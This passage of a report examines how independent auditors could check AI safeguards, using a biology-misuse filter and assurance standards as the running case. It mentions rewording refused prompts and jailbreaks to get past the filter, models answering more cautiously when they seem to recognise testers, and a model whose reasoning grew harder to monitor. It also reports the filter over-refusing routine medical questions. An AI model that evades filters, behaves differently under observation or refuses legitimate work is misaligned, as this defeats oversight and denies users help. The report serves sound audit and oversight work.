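# Auditing AI risk mitigation measures when evaluation methods are unsettled

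## What it means to audit a mitigation measure

AI companies take measures to keep their systems from causing harm, and laws and company pledges increasingly call for someone independent to check that these measures work. Many of the measures have no agreed method for checking them. A filter that the US company Anthropic runs on one of its models, Claude Fable 5, illustrates the task and the difficulty.

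Fable 5 is a general-purpose AI model released in June 2026. It outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's own assessments indicated that it could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company therefore added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect harmful output and requests for sensitive biological work (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When a classifier flags something, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities.

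The filter is a mitigation measure, meaning any step that makes a harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Measures can be technical, like this filter, organisational, such as human review of suspicious accounts, or contractual, such as limits on use. The risk that remains with the measures in place is called the residual risk. Anthropic, which develops Fable 5, is the provider. A hospital that builds Fable 5 into its own software is a deployer and may add its own measures.

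A filter can err by missing a dangerous request or by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting many false alarms. On 7 August 2026 it announced a narrower filter. Staff had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, taken comments from experts inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve a cure or a weapon). In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%. That figure measures how often the filter interrupts people, but an auditor would most need to establish how much dangerous help still gets through.

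### Evaluation, audit, certification and inspection

Outsiders had already tested the earlier version. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, put eight sets of medical questions to the model through its API, the interface that software developers use. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases, or 99.4%. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none. Anthropic's documentation said that blocked requests pass to a weaker model, but the API named Fable 5 as the model in all 1,945 refusals in the study. The researchers could not tell from outside whether the filter was blocking requests far beyond its stated scope or Anthropic was using a safeguard it had not described.

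Their study is an evaluation, a test that measures something about an AI system or a safeguard. An audit independently checks a claim or duty against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Okonkwo and colleagues did not set an acceptable refusal rate or judge whether the filter was adequate, nor did they aim to. An auditor could still use their numbers as evidence.

Usage in the field is looser than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the umbrella term, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing either a system or the organisation that runs it. A frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, combines verification and evaluation and relies on deep access to non-public information. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes external audits from internal ones,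 which a company's own staff carry out and whose results seldom reach outsiders. Only external audits are independent in the sense that matters here.

Certification ends in a certificate or mark showing that a product met a fixed list of requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, providers of high-risk systems need a conformity assessment and a CE label before they can sell them. Verma and colleagues explain that in certain cases a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a member state, does the assessment. Inspection is the job of public authorities, which act under their own legal powers, choose their own questions and can follow up with orders or penalties. An auditor has no such powers, and the readers of an unfavourable report decide how to respond.

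### The parts of an audit

The vocabulary comes from accountancy, where "assurance" is the general term for work that ends in an independent conclusion. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) gives its definitions.

Every such job has a subject, here the biology filter in a particular version over a particular period, and a party responsible for it, here Anthropic. The auditor judges the subject against criteria, using evidence, which is anything the auditor relies on, such as documents, logs, interviews and test results. After weighing the quantity and quality of the evidence, the auditor writes a conclusion for the intended users, the people who will rely on the report. One set of criteria will rarely serve both a hospital, which wants to know how often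 the filter blocks ordinary clinical questions, and a security official, who wants to know what it misses.

In an attestation engagement, the company measures its own filter and the auditor checks the resulting statement. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the filter.

Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to users. "The filter is robust" is not a suitable criterion because two auditors could interpret it in opposite ways. A limit on how many requests from a fixed list may get through is far more reliable, but it is irrelevant if the list does not resemble real attackers' requests. Without suitable criteria, an auditor working to ISAE 3000 must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. If the auditor discovers the problem after starting work and continues, the report must contain a qualified conclusion,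 an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer of opinion (a formal statement that the auditor reaches no conclusion). The exception for legally required audits is important for AI because a legislature can order an audit before anyone has written usable criteria.

### Design, operation and effect

A measure can fail because its design is wrong or because nobody carries it out. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the US body that oversees company auditors, distinguishes between these failures in financial controls. A control is effective in design if it would prevent or catch material errors when competent people operate it as prescribed. It is effective in operation if it runs as designed and the person running it has the authority and skill to do so. The standard also ranks the auditor's methods by how much evidence they ordinarily yield. Asking staff yields the least and is not enough on its own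 to support a conclusion that a control works. Watching staff work, inspecting documents and performing the control again yield progressively more.

For the filter, the design question is whether blocking everything its rules cover would stop the help that matters. Rules that covered virology but not toxicology would be a design flaw. The operating question is whether the classifier fires on the material those rules cover, on every route people use to reach the model, and whether the request then goes where Anthropic says it goes. The mismatch that Okonkwo and colleagues found between documentation and interface is a reason to investigate the operating question, but it isn't proof of a failure, because they treated the interface's model label as a best-effort signal rather than a record of routing.

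The analogy with accounting is weaker for trained classifiers. An auditor can ordinarily judge the design of a financial control by following a single transaction through the company's books. If a rule requires two managers to sign each payment, the auditor can read it and see what it prevents. A classifier's written rules shape it only through its training data, and only testing shows where its decision boundary lies. The rare-disease cases included three of Marfan syndrome from the same source, and Fable 5 answered two of them and refused the third.

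Auditors also distinguish procedural from substantive checks. A procedural check establishes that a process exists and that people followed it. For the August update, an auditor would confirm that Anthropic consulted experts, retrained the classifier and ran its tests before release. A substantive check establishes that the measure reduces the risk, so that people who want to do harm get less useful help than they would without it. The filter could pass the procedural check and still let harmful content through. Procedural checks are cheaper and easier to defend, and lawmakers rely on them. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), observes that the EU's AI Act addresses the adequacy of safeguards through checks on process.

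### What the auditor promises

Accountants offer three kinds of engagement, and they differ in what the client and the public get.

| Engagement | What the auditor promises | How a report on the filter might read (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Enough work to make a wrong conclusion acceptably unlikely, and a positive opinion | "In our opinion, the filter met the criteria in all material respects." |
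| Limited assurance | Less work, a higher risk of error, and a statement of whether anything came up | "We found nothing that leads us to believe the filter fell short of the criteria." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | To carry out steps settled with the client and report the facts, with no opinion | "We sent the 500 requests on the agreed list. The filter fired on 470." |

According to the AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, limited assurance ranges from barely more than inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance. Two reports with the same label can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and readers have to check the summary of procedures to see how much was done.

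Agreed-upon procedures look attractive when methods are unsettled, because the practitioner does not have to decide what a good result would be. Under XRB's *ISRS (NZ) 4400* (2021), New Zealand's version of the international standard, the client acknowledges that the procedures suit the purpose, the practitioner makes no representation about whether they do, and readers draw their own conclusions. Regulators, funding bodies and creditors use the resulting reports, according to IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services (ISRS) 4400 (Revised)*. The drawback is that readers must decide whether a result such as 470 out of 500 is good or alarming, and they may be the people least able to judge.

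Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four assurance levels for AI companies. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

### From open exploration to a fixed requirement

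The narrowness of the audit question and the level of assurance are separate choices. Bogen describes four kinds of audit work, from broadest to narrowest. Exploratory work looks for harms without a fixed list; for the filter, biologists might probe the model for weeks. Structured work goes through a set taxonomy of harms. Focused work examines one harm by several methods, or compares an organisation's practices with a procedural requirement. Specific work applies a defined metric, benchmark or requirement. New York City, for example, requires vendors of automated hiring tools to commission a calculation of selection rates across demographic groups.

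Narrow questions lead to action because a company that misses a numerical target has little room to argue. But they also draw attention away from anything the number doesn't measure. Bogen warns against adopting metrics too early, and points to confusion over red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Red teaming to discover unknown harms needs a broad group that is free to explore, while testing a known safeguard may work best with specialists and a fixed protocol. An audit in the strict sense is closer to the second kind because it needs criteria, but people often learn which criteria are worth having through exploratory work.

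### Why the method is in dispute

Accounting rules supply the criteria for a financial audit, such as what counts as revenue and when a debt must appear in the books, so the company and auditor argue mostly about how the rules apply. For audits of internal controls, the PCAOB has the auditor use the same recognised framework that management used. AI auditing has no equivalent. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Scientific American* that no standard existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Disputes over AI audits have five main sources.

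There is no agreed measure of the harm a mitigation is meant to reduce. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) cites Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model had a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons. That figure means little unless we know which requests Meta used and what it counted as a refusal, and even then it would not measure how far anyone got towards a weapon. Meta meant the figure to reassure, but a high refusal rate can also be a defect, as it was when Fable 5 refused 99.4% of questions about routine diagnoses. People can disagree about methods even in a mature field. Bogen recounts how the lending company Upstart and its fair-lending monitor reached an impasse over how to establish whether an equally accurate but less discriminatory model existed, because they disagreed about how to handle statistical uncertainty.

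Audit results depend on the tester's skill and effort. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes weight locking, a safeguard built into a model's numerical parameters, and reports that informed attacks recovered some of the locked capabilities. A less informed tester might have judged the safeguard effective. Okonkwo and colleagues asked each question once, and when they reworded the refused rare-disease prompts, 104 of 1,115 went through, but a determined user would keep rewording. When testers fail to break a filter, the result therefore partly reflects who tested it. A later section explains how to account for this statistically.

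Some models respond to signs of who is testing them. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity, Krywko reports. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models when the models do not appear to be under observation. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Signs of who is testing probably affect a separate classifier like Anthropic's less than a refusal habit trained into the model.

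Test results for a mitigation measure depend on the setting. Okonkwo and colleagues sent single messages without the standing instructions that a deployer would normally add, while Anthropic measured its 85% across its own products. Connecting the model to biological databases or laboratory equipment also changes the risk, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends testing the complete set-up of model and tools. A provider that publishes a model's weights can no longer enforce the filter, because anyone can run the model without it. These differences support contextual risk management, which means choosing and judging measures for the particular setting, users and affected people rather than by one threshold for the model. Bogen goes further and says the link between model-level measurements and harm in actual use is often tenuous.

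Finally, systems change after the test. The rare-disease study appeared in July 2026. By 7 August, Anthropic had retrained the classifier and named Opus 5 as the fallback model in place of Opus 4.8. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. This requires the provider to tell the auditor about every relevant change, because an outsider may notice only a shift in what the model refuses.

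## Who requires the check and what it must answer

Of the main rules for advanced AI in the EU, the United States and Britain, only an Illinois statute obliges developers to hire an independent auditor, and that duty starts in 2028. Elsewhere companies mostly assess their own measures while a public authority keeps the right to ask questions, or the check rests on a promise. This was the position in December 2026:

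| Regime | Timing | Who checks | What they check | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Provider, outside evaluators under a voluntary code, AI Office | Whether the provider assesses and mitigates systemic risks | Substantive, with thresholds set by the provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | Whether risk management leaves an acceptable residual risk | Both |
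| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | State bodies | Whether developers publish and follow their own frameworks | Mostly procedural |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | Mostly procedural |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Independent auditor, every year | Compliance with the Act's section on frameworks | Mostly procedural |
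| White House accord | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | External auditor, board committee | Model safety, with no criteria in the published deadlines | Open |
| United Kingdom | No statute | AI Security Institute, with the companies' consent | Whatever the company agrees to | Substantive, but nobody has to act on the answer |

### The EU's duties for models and for uses

Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, AI that escapes human control, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track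 and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market from that date, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply.

As worded, the duty to mitigate requires a provider to reduce the risk, so following an elaborate procedure that leaves the risk unchanged does not satisfy it. But Article 55 does not set a tolerable level of remaining risk or require the provider to bring in an auditor. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. For AI models, the AI Office does the checking and can demand documents and access to the model.

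Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show compliance some other way. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory divides each systemic risk into tiers, defined mainly by what the model can do, and decides which tiers it will accept. Its safety mitigations must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, where users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A signatory that finds the remaining risk unacceptable must not release the model.

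Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security. The signatory can skip independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if an early search found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the chapter gives no formula for doing so. Because the field is young, signatories may use this second exception often.

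The Code requires these outsiders to provide an evaluation, not an audit. Suppose outside biologists reported that Anthropic's biology filter fired on 470 of 500 dangerous requests. Under the Code, Anthropic would decide whether 30 misses fitted the tier it had set for itself. The AI Office could disagree, but Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. The first arguments over whether a safeguard is good enough will therefore probably take place in private, and other auditors will learn little from them.

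The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply according to how a system is used. They cover, among others, software that sorts job applications or assesses creditworthiness, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it set beforehand to suit the system's purpose. The measures must reduce the residual risk, for each hazard and overall, to a level the provider can judge acceptable.

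This is stricter than Article 55 in one useful respect, because a provider cannot choose the pass mark after seeing its results. Article 9 also allows risk management to vary with context, since one model may need different measures in a bank and in a hospital. But the provider picks both the metric and the threshold, and for most of the uses the Act lists, it also carries out the conformity assessment itself. An assessor can confirm that a threshold was set before the test much more easily than they can confirm that it was the right one, which supports Bogen's remark that the Act approaches adequacy through process.

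The high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet because the AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 55, which sets a less specific duty, was not delayed, so the EU is enforcing it first.

### California and New York: disclosure without an audit

California was the first US state to legislate specifically on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a framework for managing risks and a transparency report on their models. It also creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. In its findings, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links collective safety partly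 to developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. An auditor could not use this statement of intent as a criterion.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, sets out the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators face an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench policies that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, they trust the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their practices work. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better rules later.

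The scheme's provisions for trusting developers are much further along than its provisions for verifying their claims. A state office that receives a framework and a transparency report can check that both exist and agree. To verify that a filter reduces the risk, it would need reliable test results, and SB 53 supplies no method for producing them. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The law requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations, but a company that seldom used them could arguably comply by saying so.

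Neither California's nor New York's final law requires audits, a stronger option that was available to legislators in both states. California's AI policy working group recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, would have made large developers retain auditors to verify compliance and send yearly reports to the state's attorney general.

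Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, will enforce the Act and has broad authority to make rules. Its rules may supply the detail that the statute lacks.

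California has begun to organise the supply of auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes two measures from 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. However, California's SB 53 does not require developers to hire these auditors. Illinois does require developers to hire auditors, but it has no register. Virginia's legislators ordered a study of licensing.

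### Illinois: an audit of compliance

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's model but adds an audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require annual third-party compliance audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also distinguishes Illinois from California and New York on this point. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

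The auditor has to establish whether the developer complied with the Act's section on frontier AI frameworks. That section requires the developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten matters. They include:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations that follow when a model crosses a threshold;
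- the review of whether those mitigations are adequate before the developer deploys the model or uses it extensively in-house;
- the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the audit method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

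Most of this is procedural. An auditor can read the framework, compare it with what staff did, and report the differences. The Act requires the developer to describe how it applies mitigations but doesn't set a level of risk it must meet, so a developer could pass by fully following a weak framework.

A developer must comply with its own framework, so each promise in it becomes an audit criterion, and the audit is substantive where those promises are definite. If Anthropic promised in its framework that the biology filter would stop 95% of a specified set of requests, an auditor would have to find out whether it did. If Anthropic promised only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor would have little to test. This is a serious defect in the Act, because it rewards vague drafting and makes a company that commits to a number more likely to be found in breach.

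The Act offers a partial remedy by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. That ban is in the section the auditor has to check, so a published claim that the filter prevents the model from helping with weapons would fall within the audit even if the framework made no such promise. However, the ban does not cover statements the company made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The auditor may therefore have to judge whether Anthropic had reasonable grounds for its claim, which is an easier question than whether the filter works.

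The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain harmful conduct (such as a cyberattack) without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. To judge whether the filter's 30 misses matter under the Act, an auditor would therefore need to know not just how many there were, but what the model wrote in each case and whether a library or search engine offers the same information.

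The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to an established body of rules. AI safeguards have no equivalent, and the Act does not name a substitute. A smaller problem is that a newly qualifying company must retain an auditor after 90 days, so its first auditor may be able to judge the framework's design but see little of it in operation. Companies that already publish frameworks under California's law will have a longer record.

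Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An unfavourable report is not itself a violation, though it may help the attorney general find one.

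A developer can also comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as equivalent. Any such document must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and of its incident reporting. Illinois's own audit does not cover incident reporting, because that falls under a different section of the Act.

### The White House accord

No federal instrument yet meets that condition, but auditors will start work sooner under a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed the accord in September 2026, and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord gave no dates, but the White House published them on 3 December, after the companies had met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs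 will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

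The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards. This could help, because an auditor who sees the drafts can point out which standards nobody could test. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking some of their own work. Either way, the standards are internal, so each company will largely decide what its auditor measures it against, and six companies may produce six different sets of standards.

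Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The accord's main advantage over Illinois's law is that it should bring auditors into six large companies a year before the statutory duty begins. However, the Illinois law prescribes what the report must contain, requires the developer to publish it, and penalizes developers that do nothing.

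### Britain: testing without powers

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI safety, but its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests models with the companies' cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but explains that it is not enough. The institute is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will get access to new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute's assessment of a model differs from the company's. A company could therefore release a model even if the institute had shown that a safeguard fails.

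The committee identifies ten gaps. Two directly concern the check: the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The first gap on its list is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds. The MPs want government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept and which safeguards it should require. California's law and the EU's Code both leave the thresholds to the developer. An auditor would be better placed under the committee's approach, because the company under audit would not set the criteria.

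The evidence dilemma is a reason for ministers not to set thresholds too early, since a premature threshold may be based on the wrong measure for years. The committee accepts that regulation must become more flexible to keep up with the technology. It also notes that most of the leading models are developed by firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could therefore probably demand access only as a condition of selling in Britain.

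On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out new principles for AI safety. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that they included many of the committee's own. Principles alone do not give the institute a right to see a model before release.

### Effectiveness without a test

All these regimes assume that mitigation measures should work, but none specifies how to show that a particular measure does. Article 9 comes closest by requiring thresholds set in advance, but it lets the provider choose them. The legislators' omission is defensible because no agreed method existed, and a statute that prescribed one might have locked a poor test into law. They left the question to developers through their frameworks, to auditors through a reference to best practice, and to public authorities that will have to judge individual cases.

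As a result, an audit's outcome can depend as much on how a company words its promises as on its safeguards. Two developers could run identical biology filters in Illinois, each missing 30 requests in 500. If one had promised to stop 95% of them, it would be in breach because its filter stopped only 94%, while a developer that had promised to take appropriate care would probably pass.

Whether the law requires an audit also affects whether an auditor can accept it. ISAE 3000 makes an exception for legally required audits, so an auditor in Illinois could proceed without suitable criteria and qualify the conclusion. The exception does not cover audits under the White House accord, which is voluntary. Until a company has written standards that someone can test, an auditor who follows ISAE 3000 could perform agreed-upon procedures for it but could not give an opinion on whether its safeguards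 work.

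## Setting criteria when no standard exists

Suppose Anthropic asked an auditor to confirm the claim "our safeguards are effective" for its biology filter. The claim fails all five tests for suitable criteria, so an auditor working to ISAE 3000 would have to decline until someone rewrote it, unless a law required the audit. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, defines each test.

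Relevant criteria help the report's users make decisions. The claim that a filter is "effective" does not specify which harm it prevents, so it would not help a hospital choosing a model or an official worried about weapons. Complete criteria include everything that could change the conclusion. The claim leaves out nearly all of this, including whether the filter covers the API as well as the app and how often it blocks harmless questions.

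Reliable criteria let similarly qualified auditors reach reasonably consistent results. If the only criterion is "effectiveness", one auditor might send 500 blunt requests while another pays virologists to spend a month rewording them, and both could say they had tested it. Neutral criteria keep the conclusion free from bias. Without them, Anthropic could cite the 85% fall in interruptions as proof of effectiveness, although that figure does not measure dangerous help. Understandable criteria leave no room for very different interpretations. Some readers would take "effective" to mean that nothing gets through, while the company might mean that most things don't.

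To check whether a law may be too vague to audit against, ICAEW also suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same subject could both pass. This quick check works equally well on company claims. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests and one that stops 60% could both be called effective, so the word is too vague to serve as a criterion. Choosing a cheaper limited assurance audit does not solve the problem, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

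### Rewriting the claim until it can fail

The first step in rewriting the claim is to specify the harm. "The filter stops Fable 5 from helping people build biological weapons" is an improvement, but "helping" could mean anything from defining a virus to writing a production protocol. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk suggests a narrower meaning, since it requires expert-level help and excludes information available elsewhere in similar form. Biologists could use that definition to list tasks and decide before the test which answers would count as help.

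The claim must also specify who the users are. A trained virologist may lack only one detail, while a beginner needs guidance at every step, so the same answer can be decisive for the virologist and useless to the beginner. The claim should also specify how users access the model, because safeguards can behave differently in the app and the API.

A usable claim also specifies how much effort an attacker may make, including how many hours people may spend and which tools they may use, such as published jailbreaks. Okonkwo and colleagues got some refused questions through just by rewording them, without trying to break anything.

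The model version matters because Anthropic changed both the filter and the fallback model within weeks of the first outside tests. The claim should also cover the fallback model, Opus 5, because it answers the requests the filter catches, and a dangerous answer from it does the same damage.

Whether a failure rate is measured per request or per person can matter more than the number itself. Suppose a filter misses 30 of 500 dangerous requests, or 6%. If someone makes 50 attempts and each has an independent 6% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%, so more than 95% of such people would get at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from refusals and some requests may never work. But a rate that looks low per request can still be very high per person, so the claim should count the people who get an answer.

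Finally, the claim needs dates, so that everyone knows which period it covers and when it lapses. An invented version that meets all these conditions might read:

> From 1 September to 30 November 2026, no more than 5% of testers got usable help with any task on the agreed list from Claude Fable 5 with the filter of 7 August, including its fallback to Opus 5. The testers were biology graduates without weapons training. Each used the app or the API for up to 40 hours and could try any published jailbreak.

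If 4 of 50 testers succeed, this claim is false. It is still incomplete, because a company could meet it by blocking all biology questions, as Anthropic nearly did at launch. A second limit, on how many harmless questions the filter blocks, would prevent this.

The report's users must also have access to the criteria, which is a problem when the criteria include a list of weapons-related tasks. Publishing the list would help attackers and let the company train its filter on the test. ISAE 3000 allows criteria that only the intended users can see, provided the report alerts readers to this. A public report could therefore describe the list in general terms while a regulator held the full version.

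Testing cannot determine whether the limit should be 5%, 1% or 20%. Someone has to choose it, and the choice depends on where the criteria come from.

### Five sources of criteria

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can normally presume that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised body of experts issued them through a transparent process, as long as they are relevant to the users. With other criteria, the auditor has more work to do to establish that they are suitable. Five sources are available for AI safeguards:

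| Source | What the filter might have to meet (invented, except the first) | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the law | The provider assesses and mitigates systemic risks (AI Act, Article 55) | The law is specific enough for two auditors to measure the same thing |
| The provider's own thresholds | The filter stops 95% of requests on the company's list | The company has made a definite promise and a law binds it to that promise |
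| A management-system standard | Named staff review the filter's errors every month | A customer wants to know whether the company runs its safeguards in an orderly way |
| Best current practice | The filter misses no more than the best rival filter on the same tasks | Several companies have comparable test results |
| A safety case | Every step in the argument that Fable 5 is safe to release is supported | A new system relies on several measures at once |

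Most AI laws are too vague to use directly as audit criteria. Two companies could leave very different amounts of risk in place and both say they had mitigated it. ICAEW proposes that the company write down how it has applied the law to itself and why, and that the auditor then judge the company against both the law and that document. This makes the audit possible, but it lets the company decide much of what the legislature left open.

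A company's own thresholds have the same problem more directly, because the company is judged by criteria it set itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the EU's Code of Practice leaves providers to decide what counts as an adequate justification for the risks they accept. She points out that value judgements can pass for technical ones. When OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model was capable of, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could do the task but would not. This is a cautious choice when measuring dangerous abilities, and Martino Lena considers it defensible. But it reflects a preference for one kind of error over another, and OpenAI does not present it that way in its published account of the tests.

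Martino Lena also cites OpenAI's report that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released it anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. An auditor who used only OpenAI's criteria might have found nothing wrong with that decision. Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which such judgements arise, so that providers have to disclose each judgement. This would expose the circularity of auditing providers against their own criteria but would not remove it, since providers could still choose as they liked.

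ISAE 3000 suggests a way to address this problem. Auditors should consider who selected the criteria and how much room for bias the criteria leave. An engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to select them. For the filter, a public authority or a group of deployers could agree on the 5% limit with Anthropic before anyone runs the test. The large online platforms also defined their own benchmarks, and the next section describes the results.

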